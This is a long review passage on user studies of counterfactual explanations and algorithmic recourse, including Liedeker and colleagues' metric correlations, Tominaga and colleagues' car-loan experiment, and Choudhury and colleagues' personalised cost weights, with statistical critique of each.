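The overall correlation for the trust score is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004), even allowing for seven metrics. But it is small, with the trust score accounting for about 9% of the variation in average ratings (0.307² ≈ 0.09). The near-zero correlations for the other metrics are harder to interpret because combining datasets can hide relationships. If diversity goes with higher ratings in the obesity dataset and lower ratings in the mushroom dataset, the two partly cancel out.

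Some of the correlations within datasets are probably due to chance. Seven metrics, six ratings (the five questions and the combined score) and three datasets make 126 tests. If no metric were related to any rating, we would still expect about six tests (126 × 0.05 = 6.3) to pass the usual 5% threshold. These false positives would tend to come in groups because the tests overlap. For example, a metric that correlates with satisfaction by chance will often correlate with the combined score too, since satisfaction is part of it.

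Chance probably doesn't explain everything, though. With 30 counterfactuals and no real relationship, a correlation as strong as −0.64 would appear less than once in 5,000 tests. The strongest obesity result, 0.52, would appear about once in 300, which is less convincing when there are 126 tests. The difference between datasets also looks real for diversity, the only metric the table lists for both mushrooms and obesity. Even with correlations at the weak ends of the two ranges, −0.38 and 0.37, a gap this large would appear between two samples of 30 less than 1% of the time if the true correlations were equal.

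This reversal is a serious problem for anyone who wants a universal metric, because a developer who optimized diversity after it correlated with good ratings in one setting could make explanations worse in another. Liedeker and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter, since the obesity model has seven and the others have two. But with only three datasets, many other differences could be responsible.

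### The direction of people's preferences

Liedeker and colleagues take the mushroom result to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. On their scale, 1 is the best answer and 4 the worst, so this interpretation is right only if they reversed the scale before calculating correlations. They don't say whether they did. If they didn't, the negative correlation for sparsity means that people gave better ratings to explanations with more changes.

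The published averages appear to use the original scale. Understandability has the lowest average, at 1.87, while satisfaction and sufficiency of detail average 2.18 and 2.12. If high numbers were good, understandability would be the explanations' weakest point. That would be surprising, because the same group found the opposite when it asked the same five questions in an earlier study. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues had 280 people judge explanations of credit decisions, and far more of them found the explanations understandable than sufficiently detailed.

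If the correlations also used the original scale, every preference is reversed. People would have preferred mushroom explanations with more changes, and the trust score, the only metric with a significant overall correlation, would have been higher for explanations that people rated worse. The 2024 experiment offers some indirect support for a preference for more features. Participants called an explanation sufficiently detailed in about 35% of answers when it mentioned one feature, 50% when it mentioned two and 60% when it mentioned three. But these figures combine counterfactuals with two other types of explanation, and the experiment was about loans, not mushrooms. The strength of the 2026 correlations and the contrast between mushrooms and obesity are the same under either reading.

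The type of correlation is also unclear. Liedeker and colleagues describe their results as Pearson correlations, which measure how closely points follow a straight line. But when they defend the oracle score against the objection that its probabilities may be poorly calibrated, they write that their analysis relies on rank-based correlations, which use only the order of the values. The difference could matter most for the trust score, a ratio with no upper limit. A counterfactual that almost coincides with training examples can get a very large trust score, and a few such values can dominate a Pearson correlation but have little effect on a rank-based one.

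### Predicting ratings from several metrics

Researchers usually report several metrics together, and a combination might predict ratings even if no single metric does. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics. For each combination, dataset and rating, they trained five kinds of model to predict a counterfactual's average rating from its metrics. The models ranged from linear regression to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

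They evaluated these models by five-fold cross-validation. This means dividing the counterfactuals into five groups, training on four, predicting the ratings in the fifth, and repeating the process until each group has had its turn. The score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where *y*ᵢ is the real rating of counterfactual *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average rating. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. Despite the square in its name, *R*² is negative when a model does worse than that guess. The documentation for scikit-learn's *r2_score*, a common tool for this calculation, gives a small example in which the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 3, 2 and 1. The squared errors add up to 8, against 2 for guessing 2 each time, so *R*² is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

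Four of the five kinds of model did worse than guessing the average rating. The mean *R*² was −1.253 for linear regression, −1.874 for XGBoost (the type of model that made the original predictions) and −0.887 for a method that copies the ratings of the most similar counterfactuals. Random forests did best, at −0.474, but their squared errors were still 47% larger than those from guessing the average. The fifth kind of model often failed to produce an answer.

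Random forests did better at predicting satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations. Of the 127 combinations of metrics, 95 scored above zero, and the best, which used three metrics, reached 0.33. Liedeker and colleagues present this case as representative, but its mean score of 0.067 was unusually high for random forests, which averaged −0.474 overall. The 0.33 also exaggerates how well the three metrics predict satisfaction, because it is the highest of 127 noisy scores on the same 25 counterfactuals. The three metrics would need to predict ratings of new counterfactuals before anyone could rely on them.

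The negative scores are partly due to cross-validation. Žliobaitė and Tatti (2016), in *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation*, point out that even a constant guess scores below zero under cross-validation, because the guess is the average of the training examples, while the formula compares it with the average of all the examples. Leaving out one example at a time gives the constant guess a score of −0.07 with 30 examples and −0.09 with 25.

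The penalty can be much larger, depending on how researchers combine the five groups. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) distinguishes between pooling all the errors before calculating *R*² and averaging the *R*² of each group. Liedeker and colleagues don't specify which they did. Their groups contained only five or six counterfactuals, and when the ratings in a group are close together, the denominator is tiny and *R*² can become very negative. For normally distributed ratings, guessing the training average would score about −0.42 on average in groups of six and −0.63 in groups of five. If Liedeker and colleagues averaged over groups, their random forests were about as good as guessing the training average overall, and clearly better in the heart-disease case.

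Liedeker and colleagues also found that predictions got worse with more than three or four metrics, and they take this as a sign that the metrics don't provide complementary information. But small samples produce the same pattern even when every metric is informative. A linear regression on seven metrics must estimate eight numbers from 20 to 24 counterfactuals, so it fits noise as well as real relationships. If the seven metrics truly accounted for 30% of the variation in average ratings, and the metrics and ratings were normally distributed, the regression's expected *R*² would still be negative, at roughly −0.1 with 30 counterfactuals and −0.25 with 25, even with pooled errors. The metrics could therefore be moderately informative despite the poor results for linear regression.

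### Relationships too weak for the experiment to detect

Liedeker and colleagues calculate that their 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. They would need about 89 to detect a combined effect of the seven metrics that explained 15% of the variation in ratings. A true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about a third of the time, so a non-significant result in the heart-disease data shows little more than that the correlation is probably not large.

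They argue that this is enough, because a metric that can stand in for human judgment should correlate strongly with it. That is reasonable for scoring individual explanations. But benchmarks mostly compare methods, by averaging each metric over many counterfactuals. A metric that poorly predicts which of two similar counterfactuals people prefer might still identify the better of two very different methods. This experiment used only one method, so it can't test that possibility.

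Unreliable ratings make the observed correlations smaller as well. If different people would have given a counterfactual a different average rating, part of that average is noise, which no metric can predict. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the standard formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Here ρ_X and ρ_Y are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. Once the model and data are fixed, a metric such as sparsity gives the same value every time, so its reliability is 1. Liedeker and colleagues describe the reliability of their average ratings as modest, without giving a figure. If it was 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √0.6 = 0.39, and if it was 0.4, as 0.32. A correlation has to reach 0.36 to be significant with 30 counterfactuals, and 0.40 with 25. The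 experiment could therefore easily miss a strong relationship.

But correcting for this much noise barely raises a correlation that is close to zero. With a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.1 implies a true one of only 0.13, and the trust score's 0.307 becomes 0.40. For the other six metrics, opposite results in different datasets explain the low overall correlations better than noisy ratings do.

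Using one search method can weaken correlations in two ways. First, it can make ratings less reliable, because reliability depends on how much the things being rated really differ. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain that, with the same amount of measurement error, a psychological test is less reliable when the people taking it are more alike. The same holds for explanations. The combined scores of the mushroom counterfactuals had a standard deviation of only 0.17 on a scale from 1 to 4, so participants as a group saw little difference between most of them.

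Using a single method also limits the range of the metrics. Counterfactuals Guided by Prototypes is designed to keep counterfactuals close to both the original input and realistic examples, so it should produce few that are very distant or implausible. If the spread of a metric in the sample were half its spread across all methods, a correlation of 0.5 across all methods would shrink to about 0.28 in the sample. Liedeker and colleagues drew from every group of scores, which gave them a good cross-section of this method's output but could not include the kinds of counterfactual it never produces. They argue that a valid counterfactual should in principle be independent of the method that generated it, though they agree that testing other methods would strengthen their findings.

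These limits matter most for the claim that the gap is structural. The experiment shows that seven existing metrics predict average ratings poorly, but another metric might predict them better. Liedeker and colleagues plan to develop automated metrics based on theories of human judgment and check them against users' perceptions. That plan makes sense only if some calculation can approximate what people think on average.

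The low agreement between individual participants is better evidence of a structural limit, because a metric gives the same score to an explanation whoever reads it. Averaging can hide how large this disagreement is. If one person's rating has reliability ρ, the average of *k* people's ratings has reliability

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.05 and 24 raters, this comes to 0.56, so the average ratings would be moderately reliable. Yet even a perfect metric could account for only 5% of the variation in individual answers. Some of the remaining 95% might be real differences in how people experience an explanation, and some might be carelessness or different ways of using the scale. Researchers could begin to separate these by asking the same people to rate the same explanations again.

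## Car-loan applicants judging plans at different distances

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, came closer to real recourse than Liedeker and colleagues, whose participants judged explanations of decisions about mushrooms and strangers. They recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan, turned each one down in an imaginary application, and showed each one five plans based on the worker's own job, home and education. Some plans were close to the worker's current situation and others very far from it.

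On average, a plan's distance did not affect whether people thought it reasonably explained the refusal, but it did affect whether they said they would carry it out. Willingness was highest for the closest plans, fell as the distance grew, and then levelled off. This pattern supports proximity and sparsity as rough guides to which plans people would attempt, at least at short range. The finding about explanation is harder to interpret because none of the plans mentioned the real reason for the refusal.

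### An application that always failed

The participants had paid jobs, no existing loans and annual incomes under ¥10 million, and all said they planned to buy a car. Tominaga and colleagues asked them to imagine applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. The application form asked for 16 facts, including their position, education, years of service, working hours and English test score, whether they owned their home, and whether they used Facebook or LinkedIn. Two weeks later, every participant learned that the bank had rejected their application.

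The imaginary bank's only rule, which the participants never learned, was to refuse any loan larger than a quarter of the applicant's income. Someone earning ¥4.5 million would have asked for ¥1.5 million, but their limit was ¥1.125 million. That person could have got the loan by earning ¥6 million or by asking for ¥375,000 less.

Neither change appeared in any plan. Tominaga and colleagues built the plans from the profiles of 3,683 other workers, whose incomes they knew. For each participant, they looked for workers who earned a third more and would therefore have qualified for the same loan. They picked one who differed from the participant on as few facts as possible, one with the smallest total difference, and three at random. Each plan consisted of the differences between the participant and one of these five workers. Plans had between 1 and 14 changes. The researchers ruled out changes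 that nobody could make, such as losing a degree.

The researchers deliberately left income off the form. With it included, every plan would have recommended a higher income, and the only possible one-change plan would have been to earn more. Participants would then have been reacting to advice about income instead of to distance.

### Accepting an explanation and acting on it

Participants saw their current profile beside an "ideal" one, with the changes highlighted. They then rated, from 1 ("strongly no") to 7 ("strongly yes"), whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out to get the loan. Tominaga and colleagues call the first rating acceptance and the second action.

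Whether an explanation seems reasonable concerns a decision the bank has already made, while whether to act on it concerns what the applicant will do next, so the answers can differ in either direction. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's 65-year-old applicant may find age a reasonable explanation but be unable to act on it. Another applicant might doubt that a LinkedIn account has anything to do with credit but open one anyway because it takes five minutes.

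Researchers have used distance as a stand-in for both how easy an explanation is to accept and how much effort its plan takes. They assume that fewer changes make an explanation simpler and so easier to accept, and that smaller changes take less effort. An experiment that asked only whether a plan was "good" couldn't have tested these assumptions separately.

Participants also marked any change that was impossible for them. Tominaga and colleagues discarded the 72 evaluations of plans with at least one such change, which left 1,738 of the 1,810.

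### One average curve, adjusted for each person

A straight line through all 1,738 ratings could mislead in two ways. Willingness might drop quickly at first and then slowly, which a straight line can't show. And five ratings from one person aren't five independent opinions, since someone who resents the bank may mark down every plan. Tominaga and colleagues therefore used a generalized additive mixed model. In simplified form, it is

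$$\text{rating}_{iu}=\beta_0+s(x_{iu})+b_{0u}+b_{1u}x_{iu}+\varepsilon_{iu}$$

where *x* is the distance of plan *i* for person *u*. The first two terms describe people on average: β₀ is the overall level of the ratings, and *s* is a smooth curve showing how they change with distance. The computer works out the shape of the curve from the data, with a penalty for bending, so the curve bends only where the ratings justify it. The next two terms adjust the curve for each person. *b*₀ moves the whole curve up or down for someone who gives generally high or low ratings, and *b*₁ tilts it for someone who cares more or less than average about distance. The last term, ε, is whatever remains unexplained.

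Tominaga and colleagues fitted this model four times, once for each combination of question and metric. The extended version of *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* gives the full results. In the table below, a curvature of 1 means a straight line, and higher values mean a more curved one.

| Question | Metric | Average rating | Curvature | *p* for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
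| Is it a reasonable explanation? | sparsity | 3.28 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Is it a reasonable explanation? | proximity | 3.29 | 1.00 | 0.347 |
| Would you carry it out? | sparsity | 2.63 | 4.25 | below 0.001 |
| Would you carry it out? | proximity | 2.63 | 4.32 | below 0.001 |

The model showed no relationship between acceptance and either distance metric. Willingness to act fell with distance at first, then stayed roughly level. People were therefore most willing to carry out the closest plans, as recourse researchers had assumed, but distance is little help in predicting which of two distant plans they would prefer.

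All four averages are below the neutral answer of 4. The typical plan was neither convincing nor attractive, so the closest of five plans could easily be the best and still be one the applicant wouldn't follow.

### Why small changes looked suspicious

Participants explained their ratings in their own words. According to one participant's plan, the bank would have approved the loan if they had worked from home for two to four hours a day instead of less than two. They wrote "Almost same" and gave the explanation the lowest possible rating. Another participant, who had been to junior college, saw a plan whose only change was a university degree. They wrote "That's it?" and rated the explanation 2.

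A degree takes years, which is a lot of work for a car loan. But this participant was thinking about why the bank had approved someone else, and one step in education seemed too small a difference to explain the decision.

Some people found very demanding plans convincing. A plan with ten changes, including a rise from ordinary employee to company president, got a 7 for acceptance and the comment "The career is too different." Another participant called a set of ten changes, which included buying a home and having more than 20 years of service, "a solid reason". A third gave a 5 after realising "how much I'm not enough". These people seem to have expected a refusal to mean that they fell well short of successful applicants.

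Most participants can't have shared this distrust of small changes, because average acceptance didn't rise with distance. In the model, the tilt of the curve also differed between people by more than chance would explain (*p* below 0.001 for both metrics). Since the average tilt was close to zero, some people must have found distant plans more convincing and others less so. Tominaga and colleagues chose comments to illustrate the first group but don't report how many participants wrote something similar.

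### Explanations that left out the reason

Participants read that the bank would have approved them if they had had the ideal profile. The real worker behind that profile, who earned a third more, would have been approved, but matching the 16 facts on the screen would not by itself have changed the decision. A participant who worked from home for longer and reapplied on the same salary would still have been rejected. The plans were therefore not valid, as computed metrics define the term, unless a change such as a promotion brought a large enough raise.

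The person who wrote "That's it?" was therefore right to be sceptical. People may distrust small changes in general, or only those that seem irrelevant to a loan, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two. A plan to borrow ¥375,000 less would have been a useful comparison, because it has only one change, which is obviously relevant. Few applicants would probably find it suspicious.

Larger plans also had an advantage as explanations. A plan with ten changes is more likely to include a promotion or longer service, which usually go with higher pay, than a plan with one change. So these plans may have hinted at the real reason more often. If people prefer both short explanations and relevant ones, the two preferences could have cancelled each other out and produced the flat line.

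The instructions may also have helped the distant plans. Participants read that the AI proposed plans with "minimal change costs", although the researchers had picked three of the five at random. A participant who believed that becoming company president was one of the smallest changes that would work had good reason to conclude that they had fallen far short of approval.

Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima (2025), in *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection*, provide some evidence that a feature's relevance to the decision affects whether users accept a plan. They changed the evaluation function so that the search keeps irrelevant features fixed. In data from a user study with a loan scenario, minimising the new function gave more acceptable plans, and asking users which features were irrelevant worked particularly well. Distance may therefore predict acceptance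 better among plans whose changes make sense as reasons for the decision.

However, the question measures whether an explanation persuades people, and in this experiment the most persuasive explanations could be wrong. The participant who saw "a solid reason" had accepted ten differences that played no part in the decision, and the one who felt "not enough" could have had the loan by asking to borrow a quarter less.

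Some of the differences between people arise before they see any plan. *The Role of Initial Acceptance Attitudes Toward AI Decisions in Algorithmic Recourse* is a follow-up study with 534 participants, summarised by NTT (2025), the Japanese telecommunications group where Tominaga and Kurashima work. People who reacted badly to the AI's decision later thought less of the plans and were less likely to accept the decision in the end. In a Japanese version, Tominaga and colleagues (2026) specify that these people found the plans both less reasonable and less actionable. General distrust of AI could explain all these answers, so the first reaction may not have caused the later ones.

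Participants were more accepting when they felt that a plan justified the outcome, made the criteria clear, proposed feasible actions, and took account of fairness and real life. The plans in the 2024 experiment were unlikely to justify the outcome or make the criteria clear, because they left out the only criterion.

### How far to trust the willingness ratings

The comments about action are much less surprising. One participant said they would extend their working day from 6–8 hours to 8–10 "in a heartbeat". Another, whose plan was to stay longer with their employer, wrote that they only had to wait a little. People who rejected distant plans complained about time, money and the number of things to do. One of them, whose plan had 11 changes, wrote, "I don't want to change various things just to apply for a loan."

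Participants received ¥100, less than a dollar, had no actual loan at stake, and did not have to carry out any of the plans. It is easier to promise to work two extra hours a day than to do it. If people exaggerate their willingness about equally for every plan, the comparison between near and distant plans still holds, but small changes may be especially easy to promise. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, avoided this problem by measuring whether simulated applicants succeeded when they reapplied.

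The levelling-off may also have a simple explanation. A participant who answers "strongly no" to a plan with 11 changes cannot give a lower rating to a plan with 14. Tominaga and colleagues interpret it as a failure of the metrics beyond a certain threshold, but people may still prefer 11 changes to 14 even if they would make neither. The researchers' advice to set a firm upper limit on distance makes sense under either interpretation.

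It is also unclear whether people minded the number of changes in a plan (sparsity) or their total size (proximity). A plan with one change can have a proximity score of at most 1, while the ten-change plans above scored between 5.6 and 8.4, so plans with many changes were usually large in total as well. Tominaga and colleagues modelled the two metrics separately. For action, the sparsity model fit better by a wide margin (an AIC of 5,261 against 5,280, where lower is better), which suggests that the number of changes mattered more than their total size. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare plans with the same total size but different numbers of changes.

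The filter for impossible changes seems to have caught too few of them. Participants marked a change as impossible in only 4% of plans, even though many plans required things like a doctorate, and the plan to become company president stayed in the analysis. Some people may have misread the form, which asked whether each change was impossible, so "yes" meant "I can't". If so, the low willingness at long distances partly reflects plans that people could not have followed.

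### Two opposite summaries of the same experiment

Later researchers have cited this experiment to support nearly opposite conclusions. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give its main finding as a moderate correlation between distance and willingness to act. They don't mention that acceptance stayed flat or that willingness levelled off.

Kenny and colleagues also ran an adapted version in which 14 AI models played the applicants. The original materials were unavailable, so they used German credit data to make 200 plans for 39 refused applicants, all of which changed the credit model's decision. Every AI model gave lower willingness ratings to more distant plans, with rank correlations between closeness and willingness ranging from 0.15 to 0.76. This agrees with the human result and avoids the problem of invalid plans. But language models don't have to give up their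 own time to carry out a plan, and no people rated the same 200 plans, so the rerun adds little evidence about real applicants.

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) estimate how hard each person finds each kind of change, and cite Tominaga and colleagues as evidence that standard metrics fail. They write that users rated counterfactuals optimised for proximity and sparsity "poorly", and that distance was unrelated to users' willingness to accept a plan. "Accept" is misleading because it sounds like agreeing to follow a plan, when participants were saying whether the plan explained the refusal. On that question, close plans did no worse on average than distant ones, and when participants said what they would actually do, close plans did best.

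## Measuring what each change costs a particular person

Most recourse methods use the same measure of effort for everybody and never revise it after feedback, according to *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026). Choudhury and colleagues tested a measure that weights each kind of change according to the person's own choices. In their main experiment, 41 people repeatedly chose between a plan with a better proximity score and a plan that their earlier choices suggested would be easier for them. They chose the second 80.2% of the time, so their earlier choices predicted their later ones fairly well. It is less clear how much tailoring the measure to individuals contributed, because nobody tested a good set of shared weights on the same plans.

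### Fixed weights that did worse than guessing

Weighted proximity multiplies each term of proximity by a weight *w* for how hard the feature is to change:

$$\text{weighted proximity}(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{R_i}$$

Suppose the refused loan applicant has a weight of 3 for income and 1 for loan amount. Plan A, to earn $6,000 more, then has a weighted distance of 3 × 0.06 = 0.18. Plan B, to borrow $4,000 less, has a weighted distance of 1 × 0.08 = 0.08. Plan B now ranks first, whereas plan A ranked first under plain proximity. The order changes whenever the income weight is more than 1.33 times the loan weight.

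In a pilot study, Choudhury and colleagues chose the weights themselves. They invented 100,000 loan applications with five features (income, credit score, type of employer, education and loan amount), labelled half as approved, and trained a decision tree to reproduce the decisions. For refused applications, they generated the 15 nearest plans that the tree would approve. They selected 20 pairs in which one plan had the lower proximity and the other the lower weighted proximity. Twenty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose the more acceptable plan in each pair.

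The workers chose the closer plan in 63.81% of cases and the plan with the lower weighted proximity in 36.29%. In about 69% of cases they chose the plan with fewer changes. Guessing would give 50%, so proximity predicted the workers' choices better than chance, and proximity with the researchers' own weights predicted them worse than chance. Choudhury and colleagues nevertheless present the 63.81% as a failure of proximity. The researchers left out every pair on which the two measures agreed, so 63.81% is not a general success rate for proximity.

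The workers' comments suggest that the fixed weights did so badly because people differ in which changes they would rather make. One worker would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less, a preference the researchers' weights did not reflect. When workers ranked the five features by how they felt about changing them, one put credit score next to loan amount, and another put the two at opposite ends of the list.

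### Turning choices into weights

People find it hard to say how many times easier it is to change their address than their income. They find it much easier to say which of the two they would rather change. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, therefore proposed calculating the weights from choices, using a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The model gives each feature *f* a strength β, which is higher for features that are easier to change. The probability that a person would rather change *f* than *g* is

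$$P(f\succ g)=\frac{e^{\beta_f}}{e^{\beta_f}+e^{\beta_g}}$$

If someone chooses borrowing less over earning more in three out of four comparisons, the strength of loan amount should be about 1.10 higher than that of income, because *e*^1.10 is about 3 and 3/(3 + 1) is 0.75. With five features and dozens of choices, a program estimates the strengths that best fit all the choices together.

Participants usually compare whole plans, which may change several features. The program records a win for every feature in the chosen plan over every feature in the rejected one. If someone would rather borrow less and finish a degree than earn more, the program adds one win for loan amount over income and one for education over income. Choudhury and colleagues also use a prior, an initial assumption that all strengths are near zero, so that a feature nobody chose doesn't get an infinitely low strength.

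A ranking of features would be easier to collect, but Rawal and Lakkaraju prove that it can't always determine which plan is easier. In their example, one plan changes loan amount and age, and the other changes address and income. Loan amount is the easiest to change, followed by address, income and age. If the values of *e*^β are 10, 3, 2 and 1, the first plan has a 55% chance of being easier. If they are 10, 9, 8 and 1, its chance is 32%, although the ranking is the same. A ranking can't determine the choice between plans A and B either, since an applicant who finds income slightly harder to change than loan amount should still take plan A.

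Rawal and Lakkaraju tested their method only on simulated people, who chose according to the same formula that the program fitted. The simulation shows that the program can recover the strengths if people behave this way. Their earlier paper, *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), applied the Bradley-Terry model to experts' comparisons to give each feature one cost for everybody.

The strengths don't fully match the weights that a distance measure needs. The Bradley-Terry model ignores the size of a change. If Ana would rather borrow $1,000 less than earn $20,000 more, the program records that she prefers changing the loan amount to changing her income, just as it would if the raise were $500. Weighted proximity then multiplies the resulting weight by the size of the change, as if the weight measured how hard each unit of change is.

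Choices also determine only the differences between strengths, while the order of two plans depends on the ratio of their weights. Choudhury and colleagues take the negative of each strength as the cost and scale the costs to add up to 1. With their prior, however, the best-fitting strengths add up to zero, so the costs can't be divided by their total without an adjustment, which the paper doesn't describe. Different adjustments can fit the person's choices equally well but change which plan has the lower cost. For example, strengths of 0.55 for loan amount and −0.55 for income give costs of −0.55 and 0.55. Adding 1 to both gives plan B the lower cost, at 0.036 against 0.093. Adding 10 gives plan A the lower cost, at 0.633 against 0.756.

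Weighted proximity also assumes that the costs of separate changes add up. Working longer hours and taking an evening course may each be manageable, but a person may not have enough evenings for both. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) also learns from choices between plans, but it fits a Mahalanobis distance, which has terms for pairs of features as well as single features. Estimating the extra terms requires more data, since five features have ten pairs.

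Even the simpler model may have trouble getting enough data. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of estimating effort and found that Bradley-Terry methods did best, but only when language models supplied additional comparisons in place of people. Those comparisons may reflect what most applicants find difficult, but they don't account for personal circumstances, such as the evenings Ben spends caring for his father.

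### Forty-one people choosing by their own weights

For the main study, Choudhury and colleagues interviewed each participant twice on Zoom, for about an hour each time. They recruited people through student mailing lists at an American university, social media and personal contacts, and gave each participant a $30 gift card. In the first interview, participants imagined being each of 25 refused applicants in turn, and chose which of two plans they would be more willing to act on. The researchers used these choices to calculate a separate set of weights for each person.

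In the second interview, participants saw 15 new applications. Each came with two plans, one with the lower proximity and one with the lower weighted proximity under the participant's own weights. Participants chose the plan with the lower weighted proximity in 80.2% of cases. Twenty-two of the 41 did so more than 80% of the time, and only two chose the other plan in most cases.

This is a fair test of prediction, because the weights came from an earlier interview and the pairs were new. Proximity matched about 64% of choices in the pilot and only 20% here, largely because the researchers selected the pairs differently. So neither figure shows how often proximity would predict people's choices among the plans a lender would normally offer.

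The study also doesn't compare personalized weights with a single set fitted to all 41 people's choices, so it can't show what personalization adds. Most people probably find it harder to get a degree than to ask for a smaller loan. A single set of weights would capture that, and might have predicted most of the choices in the second interview. The first interview provides some evidence against this. Participants chose between plans based on proximity and plans based on shared weights from the pilot, and most chose the shared-weight plan only 40–60% of the time. But those weights came from a different group of 20 people, and the pairs of plans differed from those in the second interview.

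Participants also had to choose one plan from each of the 15 pairs, even if they would have carried out neither. Some workers in the pilot said they had picked a plan only because the other was unacceptable. Tominaga and colleagues' car-loan applicants, who rated each plan separately, were unwilling to follow most of them. So the 80.2% measures which plan people like better, but not whether they would act on it.

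Choudhury and colleagues also expected people to prefer round numbers, because they are easier to think about. In ten further pairs, participants chose the rounded version 50.64% of the time and the precise version 49.26%. One participant said they "prefer better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers". However, rounding also changed how large a change each plan required. In the researchers' example, the precise plan raises a monthly income of $5,000 to $5,257.29, and the rounded one raises it to $5,500, almost double the increase. Since the direction of rounding varied, people who always took the easier plan would have chosen round numbers about half the time. A choice between $5,257.29 and $5,250 would be a better test of whether people like round numbers.

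### Limits on a single change

Some changes are too large for a person to make. If the refused applicant can raise their income by at most $4,000, plan A, which requires a $6,000 increase, is impossible whatever the weights are. Even an applicant with equal weights, for whom plan A has the lower weighted proximity, would have to take plan B.

Choudhury and colleagues looked for such limits in nine more scenarios per person. A participant might first prefer raising their pay from $5,000 to $5,500 over reducing their loan from $10,000 to $9,000. The interviewer then increased the required pay to $6,000, $6,500 and so on, keeping the loan at $9,000, until the participant switched plans or rejected both. Someone who accepted $8,000 but rejected both plans at $8,500 had a limit between those amounts. If the participant switched, the interviewer started making the other plan harder instead.

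The limits varied between people, who often had practical reasons for them. One participant refused any plan that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another didn't think their income could rise by more than 20% unless they changed jobs.

Only the rejection of both plans is clear evidence of a limit. A participant who switches may find that the growing raise has become harder than accepting the smaller loan, which weighted proximity predicts without any limit. To rule this out, the interviewers asked participants for their reasons, so the evidence depends partly on how well participants could explain themselves. The small steps could also have affected the answers, since a raise to $8,000 may seem more reasonable just after $7,500 than it would on its own.

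### Twenty-seven correct predictions out of 32

Choudhury and colleagues combined limits and weights in a two-stage model. The first stage discards every plan in which any change exceeds the person's limit *L*, and the second picks the remaining plan with the lowest weighted proximity:

$$\min_{x'}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{R_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x_i-x'_i|\le L_i\;\text{ for every } i$$

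They report that the model predicted people's choices with 84.4% accuracy, which is 27 correct out of 32. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 93%. The interval assumes the 32 choices were independent, although some may have come from the same person.

The 32 cases came from the 369 scenarios (nine for each of 41 people) that the researchers had used to look for limits. They kept only the scenarios in which the participant found both plans acceptable, reasoning that the choice is trivial otherwise. The first stage has nothing to discard in those scenarios, so the 84.4% reflects only the weights, which had already matched 80.2% of choices in a larger set of 615. It provides no evidence that adding limits improves predictions.

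Limits may matter more than weights. The researchers classified the other 337 scenarios, 91% of the total, as ones in which participants found at most one of the two plans acceptable. A real test of the first stage would use the limits from some of a person's scenarios to predict which plans they reject in others.

Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they built the model from the same study they used to evaluate it, so the accuracy may partly reflect overfitting. This is less of a concern for the weights, which came from the first interview, than for the limits. The paper also describes the model as 34% better than measures such as proximity. That figure matches the relative difference between 84.37% and the pilot's rounded 63%, but those two results came from different people choosing between different plans. The paper does not report the accuracy of plain proximity on the 32 cases.

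### Players' ranges in UFCE and DiCE

Users can also state what they are willing to change, instead of having it inferred from their choices. *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo, 2024) describes a method in which users specify the features they would change and an acceptable range for each. The method searches for nearby examples within those ranges and tries changing one, two or three features. On five datasets, UFCE beat two well-known methods on proximity, sparsity and feasibility, but this evaluation was entirely computational.

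*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) then compared UFCE with DiCE in an online game. Players had to keep an alien called a Shub healthy by feeding it leaves from five plants. Only three of the plants affected its health, and players didn't know which. On each of three planets, they set a range of leaves for each plant and paid for their choices from a limited budget. When a choice didn't improve the diet, players in the UFCE and DiCE groups could press a help button for a counterfactual suggestion. A control group played without suggestions.

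The researchers recruited 101 volunteers and analysed data from 70: 20 with UFCE, 26 with DiCE and 24 in the control group. Players with UFCE scored higher than those with DiCE (*p* = 0.022 after correction for multiple comparisons), and both groups outscored the control group. UFCE and DiCE players were about equally good at identifying which plants mattered.

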